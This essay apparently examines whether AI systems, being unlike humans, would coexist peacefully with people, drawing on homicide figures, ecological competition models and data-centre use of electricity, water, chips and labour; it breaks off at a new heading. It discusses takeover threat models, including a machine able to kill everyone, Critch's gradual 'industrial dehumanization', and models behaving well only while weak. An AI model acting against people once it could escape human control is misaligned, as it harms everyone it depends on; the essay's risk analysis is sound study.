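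In the Uppsala figures for 2025, deaths from one-sided violence against civilians rose more than fivefold, mainly because of the massacres that reportedly followed a paramilitary group's capture of El Fasher in Sudan. The massacres are an example of what people can do to others who have the same basic needs but can't fight back.

Chickens are a harder case for the argument from difference. They don't compete with us for status, mates or political power, and they pose no threat to us, yet people kill tens of billions of them a year for meat. Machines would not want our meat, but the absence of conflict with us has done very little to protect chickens. The Foresight Institute blames our atrocities against animals on the lack of arrangements that would make dealings between species voluntary.

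People also depend on the same laws and environment, which gives them reasons not to harm each other. A murderer may go to prison, and a factory owner who poisons the air has to breathe some of it. Prison would do little to deter software that can run somewhere else, and a machine that needs only electricity and cooling could tolerate air that would kill people. But machines share some infrastructure with us, such as the power grid, and for now they rely on people to keep it working.

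Human restraints often fail. The UN figures imply that partners and other family members commit roughly a fifth of all homicides, even though fellow feeling ought to be strongest at home. Machines might also have restraints that people lack. A developer can test a model in thousands of situations before releasing it, which nobody can do with a new neighbour, and training on human text may teach a model our norms along with our vices. It is hard to say whether a machine would be more or less restrained than a person without knowing how reliably such training works under pressure.

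### An agent that could harm everyone

How much restraint matters depends on what the machine can do. A chess program with no conscience is harmless. Even a very hostile person usually kills few people, because killing on a large scale takes a lot of help. Uppsala University counted at least 94,700 deaths in the war between Russia and Ukraine in 2025, about 62% of battle-related deaths worldwide. Killing that many people took two states and their armies. Soldiers can desert and officials can stall, but a machine that could do the work of an army wouldn't need anyone else's cooperation.

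Suppose a machine is a hundred times less likely to kill than the average person. In 2024 there was about one killing for every 13,500 people, so the machine's chance of attacking in a given year would be one in 1.35 million. That would be a very small risk if the machine could kill only one person, but if its attack would kill everyone, the expected toll would be about 6,000 deaths a year from that machine alone.

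This is still only about a hundredth of the toll from all human violence, so the argument from difference could hold even for a machine with that much power. But a hundred such machines acting independently would be about as deadly, on average, as the whole of humanity. So would a single machine that was at least as violent as the average person. Averages also understate the stakes, because an attack that killed everyone, unlike human violence, would leave no survivors to rebuild.

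Nobody knows the real probability, and we might not be able to learn it even from a long record of good behaviour. The choices of a billion different people are at least partly independent, so they are evidence about people in general. A billion conversations with copies of one model mostly test the same dispositions repeatedly, usually when the model has little power and little to gain from hurting anyone. A cashier who has never stolen from a till with £50 in it might still steal from an open vault. To learn how a powerful machine would behave, developers would need evidence from situations in which it believed it could do serious harm and get away with it.

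## What does ecology say about unlike species sharing an environment?

No machine has yet been able to harm everyone with impunity, but people have long had something like that power over other species. Some species have done well alongside us, many have barely been affected, and others have gone extinct. Both optimists and pessimists about AI cite this record.

Ecology only partly supports the idea that unlike species get along. Two species can live side by side more easily if they need different things. But different needs don't protect a species from a neighbour that becomes too numerous or changes the environment for its own purposes.

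### Three routes to extinction

Richards and colleagues reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. They know of no species except ours that has done this, and they point out that the reverse has also happened. In the Late Devonian period, plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere, which scientists believe helped cause a mass extinction. Three-quarters of all species died out, many of which were probably more intelligent than plants.

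According to the essay, one species drives another extinct in one of three ways. It competes with the other for resources, hunts or over-consumes it, or changes the climate or habitat until the other can't survive there. Richards and colleagues argue that none of these applies to AI "as it stands". People supply AI with its resources. AI cannot physically hunt us, and to kill on a large scale it would need control of weapons that governments would first have to build. Its effect on the climate is also up to us, since people build the data centres.

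They also consider whether a superintelligence could manipulate people into building power stations or using weapons for it. They propose training people and developing software to resist manipulation, as we already do with phishing emails. That seems a modest defence against a system that out-thinks everyone, though it would help against weaker systems and human fraudsters.

All three arguments rely on people controlling what AI gets, whether electricity, weapons or new buildings. If people lost that control, all three protections could fail together. None of the arguments relies on machines being unlike us. The Devonian example even suggests that being unlike offers little protection, because the plants harmed fish as a side effect of growing, without hunting them or competing for their food.

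### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

Another optimistic argument starts from the way different species usually coexist. We could probably destroy the world's bees, which sometimes sting us, but we protect them because they pollinate our crops. Jellyfish are more of a nuisance, but swimmers just avoid them, and nobody tries to exterminate them. Most of us never think about plankton. Such relationships of mutual benefit, avoidance and indifference are far more common than cases in which one species wipes out another.

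Even a predator and its potential prey can benefit each other. Ethiopian wolves wander among gelada monkeys without attacking the young, which would be easy to catch. The leading explanation is that the wolves find more rodents near the monkeys, and the wolves' presence keeps other predators away.

On this view, greater capability shouldn't change the pattern. It would make it easier for a machine to attack us, but also to avoid us or cooperate with us. If people invented a device that could electrocute whole schools of jellyfish, a smaller version might let a diver deal with only the jellyfish in the way. If we could talk to ants, we might trade with them to have them inspect spaces too small for us. So unless we have reason to think capability favours attack in particular, the mix of outcomes in nature is our best guide.

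A machine able to kill us would not necessarily do so, but reducing the resources that every option requires can change which option is best. Suppose a machine could gain 50 units of resources by seizing some land, using up 100 in the process, or gain 20 by cooperating with the people who live there, using up 5. Seizing the land would leave it 50 units worse off and cooperating would leave it 15 better off, so it would cooperate. If it became more capable and needed only a tenth of the resources for either option, cooperating would leave it 19.5 units better off and seizing the land would leave it 40 better off, so it would seize the land.

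Cooperation would have remained the better choice if it had been worth 60. When the stronger party has little to lose, the choice depends mostly on how much the weaker party can provide compared with how much the stronger could take. We can't infer this from the number of peaceful relationships in nature. Many of the species we ignore live in places where we have little to gain, such as the deep sea, and a list of our present neighbours leaves out the species we have already driven extinct.

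The argument's standard for a good outcome is also low. By that standard, our relationship with mosquitoes counts as avoidance, because we kill vast numbers of them without endangering mosquitoes as a group. If machines treated us that way, humanity would survive, but most people would still call the result a catastrophe.

### Is competition fiercest between similar species?

In *The Origin of Species*, Darwin gave a reason to expect less competition between unlike species. He thought the struggle for existence would almost always be most severe between members of the same species, because they live in the same places, need the same food and face the same dangers. Closely related species would generally have the next most severe struggle. He cited a species of swallow that had declined in parts of the United States as another spread, and a small Asian cockroach that had driven out its larger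 relative across Russia.

Darwin thought that unlike species could still compete. Locusts and grazing mammals have little in common, but they eat the same grass. From 1859 to 1872, he kept a warning in *On the Origin of Species* that the struggle is often severe between beings "remote in the scale of nature", as the comparison of editions at Darwin Online shows.

Plants are convenient for testing his claim about members of the same species because they stay in place and researchers can count their neighbours. Adler, Smull and colleagues, in *Competition and coexistence in plant communities* (2018), screened more than 5,400 publications and found only 39 studies that measured how plants were affected by both their own species and others. In 67% of the species pairs, both kinds of neighbour did harm, and competition was on average four to five times as strong within a species as between species.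 In nearly all the remaining pairs, plants were harmed by their own species but benefited from the other.

This supports Darwin, but many of the studies looked at established plant communities, where species that competed too fiercely may already have disappeared. Ecologists call this the ghost of competition past. The gap was smaller in experiments where researchers had chosen the mixture of plants themselves, which is consistent with this explanation. Adler and colleagues also suggest other reasons for the smaller gap, such as the experiments being too short and too small to capture everything that helps species coexist.

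Later reviews give Darwin less support. Kinlock (2019) reanalysed published data on 31 plant communities and found that interactions within a species were only sometimes more intense than those between species. Shinohara and Ohsaki (2025), in *Competitive ability underpins the effect of spatial aggregation on plant performance*, pooled 12 studies in which plants grew either in clumps of their own species or mixed at random with others. Some plants did worse in clumps and others did better, so a plant's own species is not always its worst neighbour.

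Plants benefited from clumping with their own kind when their competitors were taller, but how closely the species were related didn't predict the benefit. These studies covered only non-woody plants, apparently growing in fertile, well-watered soil, so they don't overturn the larger review. But they suggest that a small plant may suffer most from a much bigger neighbour of another species. Darwin saw something similar when he let a small plot of mown turf grow freely. The more vigorous plants killed the weaker ones, and nine of the twenty species died out.

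All plants need light, water and nutrients, so even the most dissimilar plants in these studies had more needs in common than a person and a data centre do. The results may therefore overstate how much people and machines would compete. But they also show that a neighbour's strength can matter as well as its similarity, and a superintelligence could differ from people in strength far more than one plant species differs from another.

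### The competition equations

Ecologists have a simple way to separate the effect of similarity from the effect of strength. In the 1920s, Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed equations for two species that compete with each other. One common version is:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + a₁₂N₂) / K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (1 − (N₂ + a₂₁N₁) / K₂)

N₁ and N₂ are the population sizes of the two species, and the left-hand sides are how fast those populations change. r₁ and r₂ are the growth rates when there is plenty of room. K₁ and K₂ are the carrying capacities, the population of each species that the environment could support if the other were absent.

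The cross-competition coefficient a₁₂ measures how much room each member of the second species takes from the first. If it is 0.5, two more members of the second species take as much room as one more member of the first. If it is zero, the second species has no effect on the first. The coefficient a₂₁ measures the first species' effect on the second.

To find out whether the first species can survive, suppose that the second has filled the place and a few members of the first arrive. N₂ equals K₂ and N₁ is close to zero, so the first species will grow only if:

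a₁₂ × K₂ < K₁

The first species can recover from low numbers only if the second, at its full population, leaves some room for it. The second species can recover from low numbers if a₂₁ × K₁ < K₂. When both conditions hold, whichever species becomes rare will recover, so the two coexist.

Suppose each species has a carrying capacity of 100 and both competition coefficients are 0.5. A population of 100 of either species takes up room for 50 of the other, which is less than 100, so they coexist. Their numbers stop changing when N₁ + 0.5N₂ = 100 and N₂ + 0.5N₁ = 100, which gives about 67 of each.

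Suppose the second species' carrying capacity rises to 300 and nothing else changes. At 300 members, it takes up the room of 150 members of the first species, whose own capacity is only 100. The first species therefore dies out, however many members it started with. With the second species' capacity at 300, the first can survive only if a₁₂ is below one third.

The table below shows where the numbers settle in several cases. The first species' carrying capacity is always 100, and a₂₁ is always 0.5.

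| Second species' carrying capacity | Effect of each member on the first species (a₁₂) | First species | Second species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 67 | 67 |
| 150 | 0.5 | 33 | 133 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0 | 200 |
| 300 | 0.5 | 0 | 300 |
| 300 | 0.3 | 12 | 294 |
| 300 | 0.1 | 74 | 263 |

The first species can therefore die out even though the two species' needs overlap no more than before. Adler and colleagues use a measure of overlap that, in this version of the equations, is the square root of a₁₂ × a₂₁. It is 0.5 both when the two species coexist at 67 each and when the second has driven out the first. Adler and colleagues warn that low overlap makes coexistence easier but doesn't guarantee it.

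The average overlap in the plant data was 0.21, where 1 would mean that the two species compete with each other as strongly as with their own kind. Even at this low level, if both competition coefficients were 0.21, a species would die out once its competitor's carrying capacity was about five times its own. Humans' carrying capacity has grown far more than fivefold since the invention of farming, and the number of machines could grow much faster.

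If these equations applied to people and machines, the amount each machine could safely take from us would shrink as the number of machines grew. If the world could support a hundred times as many machines as people, each machine would have to take less than a hundredth of the room a person takes. Only machines that took nothing we need would be safe for us in any number.

More hopefully, machines might raise our carrying capacity as well as their own. If both capacities in the example rose to 300, the two species would coexist at 200 each, twice what either could have reached alone at the start. Better crops and cheaper energy could have this effect, but machines would have to provide them and leave us enough land to use them.

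Coexistence is also a weaker result than mutual benefit. In the first example, each species ends up with 67 members when it could have had 100 alone. With a coefficient of 0.3 and a competitor whose carrying capacity is 300, the first species loses 88% of its numbers, but an ecologist could still correctly call this coexistence because the species survives.

### Extinction without hostility

People have done to many species roughly what the second species in the example does to the first. Farming and industry let our population grow enormously, and we took much of the land that other species needed. IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, estimated in 2019 that about a million animal and plant species face extinction. It ranked changes in how people use land and sea as the largest direct cause of damage to nature in recent decades, ahead of hunting, fishing and other direct exploitation.

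People can clear land without any hostility towards the animals on it. An orangutan needs a forest for its fruit and nesting trees, and a farmer who likes orangutans may still want the same ground for oil palms. A machine that needed land for solar panels could displace people in the same way.

An animal can also suppress another species without competing with it. On the heaths near Farnham in Surrey, Darwin at first saw no young fir trees outside the old planted clumps. When he looked between the stems of heather, he found thirty-two tiny ones in a single square yard. Cattle had been eating them back for years. Judging by its rings, one had failed to grow above the heather in 26 years. Where landowners had fenced parts of the heath, firs grew so thickly that they couldn't all survive.

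The firs recovered because somebody else had put up a fence. Endangered animals often depend on similar protection. They survive because some people enjoy them or think it wrong to let them die out, even when the animals are of little practical use, and those people can set land aside and restrain others. If machines became far stronger than people, no third party could protect people from them. Protection would have to come from the machines themselves or from limits that people had imposed on them earlier.

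Our record with other species isn't uniformly bad. IPBES estimates that there are about eight million animal and plant species, and it does not count roughly seven in eight of them as facing extinction. Many of these live in places we have barely touched, or tolerate farms and cities well. But industry is only a few centuries old, so it is too early to treat their survival as evidence that they could live alongside us indefinitely. Their survival would be even weaker evidence if our demand for land kept growing.

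### Why mutualisms last and how they end

With negative coefficients, the same equations describe mutualism, in which each species helps the other. Suppose each species has a carrying capacity of 100 and both coefficients are −0.2, so that every five members of one species make room for one more member of the other. Both populations then settle at 125.

Richards and colleagues say that natural selection is very likely to produce mutualism and cooperation between species. The many relationships between flowers and pollinators, and between animals and their gut bacteria, support this. But although mutualism often evolves, it may not last once circumstances change.

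A mutualism needs some protection against cheats, which are partners that take the benefits without providing any in return. Mohseni, drawing on work by biologists, describes two mechanisms. With partner choice, an organism leaves or avoids a bad partner, as a bee may stop visiting flowers that contain no nectar. With sanctions, it stays but penalizes the cheat. For example, soybean plants get nitrogen from bacteria that live in their roots, and the plants seem to reduce the oxygen supply to bacteria that don't provide it.

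Both mechanisms require leverage. A bee can punish an empty flower only because the plant needs its pollen carried, and the soybean can punish its bacteria because it controls something they need. The punishment must also be large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. Suppose a bacterium can save 20% of its resources by cheating. If the plant detects half of the cheats and takes 30% of the resources of each one it detects, a cheat loses 15% on average, which is less than it saves, so cheats will spread. Mohseni applies the same reasoning to competing AI models, where the sanctions might come from developers who retire a bad model or customers who abandon it.

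Mutualisms often break down when one partner stops needing the other, but they can last a very long time when both still need each other, even if the partners are very unequal. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that usually produce most of its energy, may be the most durable example. Their ancestors were free-living bacteria that moved into another cell more than a billion years ago, and nearly all animals, plants and fungi still depend on them.

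The partnership between mitochondria and their host cells has not been equal, though. Most of the mitochondrion's genes moved to the cell's nucleus, which put the host in control, and mitochondria can no longer live on their own. Mohseni argues that very unequal partnerships last either because the stronger partner still needs what the weaker one provides or because it controls the weaker one's reproduction. In the second case, the stronger partner sets the conditions under which the weaker one survives.

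Some hosts can do without even mitochondria. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in animal guts, has lost its mitochondrion completely. Its ancestors lived without oxygen and produced energy in other ways, so they no longer needed the mitochondrion for energy. They still needed it to help make iron-sulphur clusters, small structures that many proteins require to work. After they acquired bacterial genes for making these clusters elsewhere in the cell, the mitochondrion disappeared. This case is rare, but it suggests that a host can keep a partner that has lost most of its uses and then lose it once the last use is gone.

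Domestication is another very unequal mutualism. There are well over a billion cattle in the world, far more than there would be without people. We decide which of them breed and when most of them die, and their wild ancestor, the aurochs, has been extinct since the seventeenth century. Cattle have benefited greatly from us by the ecological measure of population size, but people considering a similar relationship with AI would probably want to know more than how many humans it would support. The arrangement also depends on the stronger partner's continued interest. The number of working horses, for example, fell after tractors arrived.

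### Where the comparison with species breaks down

One reassuring difference between AI systems and wild species is that the number of AI systems currently depends largely on what people choose to build and pay for. Wild species reproduce on their own, so their numbers tend to grow until something stops them. Ecological carrying capacity would matter more for AI if machines could build their own factories and power stations, or if competition between companies left people with little choice about whether to expand.

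Mohseni notes that the way people select AI systems is closer to domestication than to natural selection. For now, we do the domesticating, which gives us control that the orangutan never had over the farmer. Hendrycks's argument that competition weakens human checks is a reason to doubt that this control will last.

Designed systems can also change much faster than species. A plant can take many generations to evolve to need less water, whereas engineers can redesign a cooling system in a few years. They might reduce how much machines take from people, or find a profitable new use for a resource that machines had left to us. The coefficients in the competition equations, which ecologists often treat as fixed, would then depend on design decisions and prices.

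Unlike plants, machines and people can also plan ahead. A machine might preserve people because it expects them to be useful in fifty years, and people might agree to limits on machines before a conflict begins. But planning also allows the pre-emptive attacks that Hobbes attributed to distrust.

Humans and AI are also less clearly separate competitors than two species are. A farmer who loses a field to a data centre may really be losing it to the centre's human owners, and the ecological comparison can hide such conflicts between groups of people.

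Perhaps the largest difficulty in applying ecology to AI is that humans are the only example of a species far more capable than all the others. We could not predict how a second such species would behave from thousands of plant comparisons, especially if people had designed it. Human history does show that a capable species can protect some species, ignore others and destroy many more by using their land. To estimate how much room machines would take from people, we would have to measure what the machines use, starting with electricity, land, water and metals.

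## Which resources do machines share with people, and which do they get from people?

So far, machines use only a small share of what people need, and people supply almost everything machines run on. Data centres, which house the servers that train and run AI, used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025. AI's share was smaller, because data centres also handle email, films and bank payments. But AI's electricity use is growing quickly and has already caused serious disputes in a few places.

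The table lists the main inputs. People and machines both use the first five, and the last two consist mostly of human work. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours.

| Input | Who else uses it | Who supplies it | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Homes, hospitals, factories | Power companies | 485 TWh in 2025, with about 1,000 TWh expected in 2030 |
| Land | Farms, towns, forests | Landowners and planning authorities | About 1 million hectares if solar farms supplied all the electricity expected in 2030 |
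| Water | Farms, homes, factories | Utilities, rivers and wells | About 560 billion litres a year |
| Memory chips | Phones, laptops, cars | A handful of manufacturers | Shortage expected until at least the end of 2027 |
| Copper | Buildings, vehicles, power grids | Mines and smelters | About 2% of world demand by 2030 |
| Operation and repair | Every other industry | Technicians and engineers | Between 100 and 1,000 long-term jobs at one large site in Texas |
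| AI research | Other fields that need the same scientists | Researchers, with growing help from AI | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026, by the company's own count |

### Electricity

Data centres used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. The International Energy Agency (IEA) put the 2025 figure at 485 TWh in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Use rose 17% that year, and 50% at data centres built for AI. In April 2025 the agency expected the total to reach 945 TWh in 2030. It later raised this forecast to 950 TWh and then, in November 2026, to 1,000 TWh, as Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports.

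That would be about 3% of the 33,600 TWh that the IEA expects the world to use in 2030, as reported in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Data centres would account for roughly a tenth of the growth in world demand between 2025 and 2030. India's air conditioners alone would add more than 110 TWh. But the growth is very uneven, and in the United States data centres are likely to drive about half of the increase in demand this decade, according to Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026).

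AI is becoming more energy-efficient, but its total energy use hasn't fallen. The IEA says the energy needed for each AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If the energy per task falls to a tenth while the number of tasks grows twentyfold, total use still doubles. The type of task also matters. If simple AI text queries replaced every ordinary internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, but making a video or having an agent work through a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short written answer.

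Annual totals also hide shortages that last only a few hours. Texas set its record for electricity demand, about 91 gigawatts, on 22 July 2026, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*. Cold weather can be even more dangerous. In February 2021, power cuts during a winter storm left millions of Texans without heating, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. A data centre that kept running through such a night would compete with people for the electricity they need for heating, even if there was plenty during the rest of the year.

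A Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires grid companies that cut off customers in an emergency to also cut off non-critical large users that connected after 2025. Lawmakers chose this rule to protect people, and a self-interested machine that didn't care about us would accept it only if it had to.

### Do data centres raise household bills?

Higher demand doesn't always raise bills, because much of the cost of a power system is fixed. Suppose a town pays $50 million a year for its power station and lines and uses 500 million kilowatt-hours, or 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre uses another 500 million from spare capacity, the price falls to 5 cents, ignoring fuel. If the data centre instead requires new equipment costing $80 million a year, and everyone shares the cost equally, the price rises to 13 cents. If the data centre pays for the new equipment itself, the town still pays 10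 cents.

The IEA makes the same point by comparing grids to airlines, which can lower average fares on routes that are reliably busy. It warns that data centres are harder to plan for than most customers, because they are built faster than power stations and their owners often ask for a bigger connection than they need at first.

Studies of actual electricity prices have found effects in both directions. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser et al., 2025) found that faster growth in a state's electricity use between 2019 and 2024 tended to go with lower average prices. But the study covered demand growth from all sources, and its data stop before much of the recent AI construction.

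By contrast, the independent monitor of PJM, the grid that serves about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, estimated that existing and planned data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of reserving power-station capacity for the year beginning in June 2025. That is about $140 for each person served, though businesses pay part of it. PJM had little capacity to spare, so its case is probably a better guide to what happens when data centres are built faster than power stations.

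### The pause in Texas

In Texas, the main dispute is about electricity that data centres have requested but not yet used. By the summer of 2026, large users had asked the state's grid operator, ERCOT, for 474 GW of connections, more than five times the record demand. About 90% of this was for data centres. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to stop connecting new data centres until they had audited every project. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) lists the information he wanted, including each project's power and water use, financing, ownership and effects on neighbours. In September he told the state's environmental agency to pause permits as well.

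Most of the 474 GW will probably never be built. If the data centres in the queue all ran constantly, they would use about 3,700 TWh a year, nearly four times what the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030. In *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*, Kern (2026) quotes the chair of the state's utility commission, who said "a lot of that load will not actually come here". Kern also suspects that developers have inflated the queue by filing duplicate requests.

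Texas's pause on data centre interconnections may not have covered data centres that generate all their own power on site, or those in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's area, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026). A developer could therefore avoid the queue by installing gas turbines. This would leave more grid electricity for homes but expose neighbours to the exhaust.

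Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws. The environmental agency resumed its permit reviews later that month, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The first permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX data centre, although ERCOT had not yet published its findings, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

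KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% of the projects had answered the audit's questions by 3 December, but only six of more than 400 had indicated that they might make their individual answers public. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December. Even people with the power to stop a data centre may lack the information they need to decide whether to do so.

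Data centre companies and their customers compete with other residents for electricity and water, so the conflict is between people. In Abilene, home to a huge AI campus, they also compete for housing. Kern reports that rents there have risen by nearly 50%, while the city's sales tax revenue was running 34% ahead of the previous year. Landlords have gained at tenants' expense, and the servers have no stake in the outcome. If machines did act on their own goals, the same shortages could set them against people directly, and a governor might find it much harder to stop machines than people by sending a letter.

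### Compared with food and warmth

An average person needs about 2,300 kilocalories of food a day, or about 2.7 kilowatt-hours. For 8.2 billion people, this comes to roughly 8,000 terawatt-hours a year, more than 16 times the electricity data centres used in 2025. People can't use electricity as food, so the two needs overlap mainly where food and electricity production require the same land.

A hectare of solar panels in a sunny place generates about a million kilowatt-hours a year, so supplying the 1,000 TWh expected in 2030 would take about a million hectares of panels. That much average wheat land produces enough calories for about 15 million people. But the world has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland, so even if every panel stood on a former field, farmers would lose only one hectare in 1,600. Many panels would go on roofs or in deserts instead, and gas plants need much less land.

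A typical British home with gas heating burns about 11,500 kilowatt-hours of gas a year. Data centres used about as much energy in 2025 as 42 million of these homes get from gas. That is about 0.4% of the world's energy use, which the IEA's figures imply is about 120,000 terawatt-hours a year, including fuel for heating, vehicles and factories.

Data centres consume a lot of water compared with what people drink, but little compared with what it takes to grow people's food. The IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimated that data centres consume about 560 billion litres a year, including the water used to generate their electricity, and that this could reach 1,200 billion by 2030. At two litres a day each, people drink about 6,000 billion litres a year, so data centres consume nearly a tenth as much. Growing one person's food takes thousands of litres a day, mostly from rain. At 3,000 litres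 a day, 560 billion litres would grow food for only about half a million people.

Whether a data centre competes with people for water depends largely on where the water comes from. One beside a large river may have no noticeable effect on anyone's supply, but in a dry region it may compete with a town's residents. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* mentions Corpus Christi, which faces persistent, severe droughts. Developers can save water by cooling servers without evaporating it, but this often takes more electricity, so it may ease a water shortage while adding to an electricity shortage.

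All these shares are small partly because there are still relatively few machines. Data centres' electricity use is on course to double between 2025 and 2030. If it kept doubling every five years, and solar farms supplied all of it, the farms would cover an area the size of the world's cropland by around 2083. Money, materials or public patience would probably run out long before then. But as in the competition equations, small demands add up when there are enough machines, so today's small overlap is weak evidence about a world in which machines could build more machines without human permission.

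### Chips and metals

Memory chips are the clearest case of AI using something that people would otherwise have bought. AI processors need a fast type called high-bandwidth memory, which the IEA expects to stay scarce through at least the end of 2027. According to Micron, one of the main manufacturers, this memory takes about three times as much silicon wafer as the same amount of ordinary memory. Micron announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling its Crucial brand of memory to consumers so it could supply larger, faster-growing customers.

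Data-centre owners are already outbidding people who want a cheap laptop, much as Mohseni warned that machines might outbid people. Laptops are much easier to give up than food, but buyers would have no more protection if land were scarce.

Competition for metals is mild so far. *Energy and AI* projected that by 2030 data centres would need about 2% of the world's copper and about 11% of its gallium, a metal used in power electronics. China refines nearly all the world's gallium, so a trade dispute could cause a shortage even when there is plenty in the ground. Unlike electricity, metals can be reused, and people can recover most of the copper in a data centre when it is demolished.

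Such shortages also limit how much machines can take. The IEA says a lack of memory chips, chip packaging and power equipment has held down its forecast of data centres' electricity use. More than 2,500 GW of power stations, batteries and large users are waiting for grid connections worldwide, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026). For now, a machine trying to expand quickly would face the same delays as everyone else.

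### How much of the work machines can do

A self-interested AI would have to rely on human labour at nearly every stage of production, although some stages need much less of it than they used to. In mining, driverless trucks carry much of the iron ore at the largest sites in Western Australia, and Rio Tinto's trains take it to port without drivers. People still set the explosives, change the tyres and decide where to dig. Chip factories are even more automated. Overhead robots carry silicon wafers between machines, and people hardly touch them. But the most advanced machines, built by the Dutch company ASML to print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, have around 100,000 parts each and need skilled engineers to maintain them.

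Construction has changed much less. Thousands of people worked on the Abilene campus, where the developers had delivered six of eight buildings by September 2026. Running the campus takes far fewer people. Oracle representatives have said it will provide 1,000 long-term jobs, while the Texas Tribune put the number of people needed to run it at about 100. The finished buildings can draw about 618 megawatts, roughly as much as 600,000 households use by the IEA's rule of thumb.

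A workforce of 100 could still be indispensable. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training one of its language models on about 16,000 processors, reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Faulty hardware caused most of them. Software handled all but three without much human help, typically by restarting the work. But restarting doesn't repair a broken processor, and without technicians the supply of working processors would slowly shrink.

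Machines also depend on people for electricity. A nuclear plant usually employs several hundred people, and crews have to repair power lines after every bad storm. Line repair is difficult for robots because each fault is in a different place and the ground may be flooded or covered in branches. Factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, but most industrial robots repeat a few movements in a fixed spot. More flexible robots are coming slowly. In January 2026, Hyundai said its humanoid robot Atlas would start putting car parts in order at a factory in Georgia in 2028 and move on to assembling components by 2030.

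Automation has advanced most quickly in research, at least by one company's account. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to judge who had led each piece of work, so the figure needs an outside check. Even if it is accurate, it covers only work done on computers, and a model that designs a better chip still needs someone to build the factory.

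Averaging these figures wouldn't show how dependent machines are on people. Suppose machines did all the mining, chip-making, construction and research, but only people could repair power lines. If the people left, the machines would carry on for a while, but their output would fall towards zero as the lines failed. Their long-run dependence would be close to 100%, even though they did most of the work. It might stay that high for years, then drop sharply once robots learned the last necessary job.

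### Harm by side effect

An industry can also harm people without using anything they need, as the Devonian plants harmed fish. Data centres already do this on a small scale through their carbon emissions. Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion* reports that the IEA expects these emissions to rise by 70% by 2030, with coal supplying about half the electricity for China's AI data centres and gas about 60% in the United States. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* reports that by August 2026 developers were planning about 180 GW of gas plants linked to American data centres, almost as much as the European Union's total gas capacity.

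The IEA projects that data centres will still produce only about 2% of the power sector's emissions in 2035, and AI may reduce pollution elsewhere. The agency estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save about 3,600 TWh of energy a year by 2035 if industries adopted them widely. That is more than three times what data centres are likely to use in 2030. But if AI also speeds up economic growth, the world's energy demand could rise by 1% to 4%, which might cancel the saving.

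In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how side effects could become fatal. He imagines companies handing their management to AI one after another because those that do grow faster. These companies, from mines to factories, increasingly trade with each other until they can keep going without people. Nobody is in charge of the whole network, and the harm doesn't require any machine to be hostile to people. The network gradually uses up or destroys things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air, until people can no longer survive.

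Critch later called this kind of process "industrial dehumanization". In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI*, he favours building up industries that exist to serve human needs, such as healthcare, so that more of the economy keeps depending on people being alive and well.

A commenter on that post doubts that people would last long enough to die this way. Technology able to run an economy without us would probably also make it easy to kill everyone quickly, deliberately or by accident, and the commenter expects that to happen first. This objection depends on attack being much easier than defence. If people and friendly machines could reliably stop engineered plagues and similar weapons, slow damage to the environment might become the greater danger. The commenter also asks how encouraging human-specific industries would work in practice.

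The history of air pollution gives some reason to think that people can prevent such damage. Emissions of the main air pollutants in the United States fell by more than three-quarters between 1970 and 2020, while the economy more than tripled. But the people who breathed the air could vote and sue. If the owners of an industry were machines that needed neither workers nor customers, pollution laws would protect people only as long as people could enforce them.

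Machines would share some environmental interests with people. Servers are harder to cool in hot weather, floods can destroy them, and chip factories need extremely pure water. A machine might therefore want a stable climate for its own reasons, but it could tolerate changes that people could not. Nearly all energy used ends up as heat. If machines used a hundred times as much energy as the whole world does today, and got it from a source such as nuclear fusion, the waste heat alone would warm the planet by roughly 3°C, about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Machines could adapt by building better cooling systems or moving to colder places, but farmers would still lose harvests.

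## Would a machine with plenty of its own still want what people have?

Data centres still use only a small share of the world's energy and land, and a more capable machine could get most of what it needed from deserts or from space, so it might have no reason to bother people. The usual reply is that for many goals no amount of resources is enough, so the machine would also take what people have.

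### From a harmless goal to a need for resources

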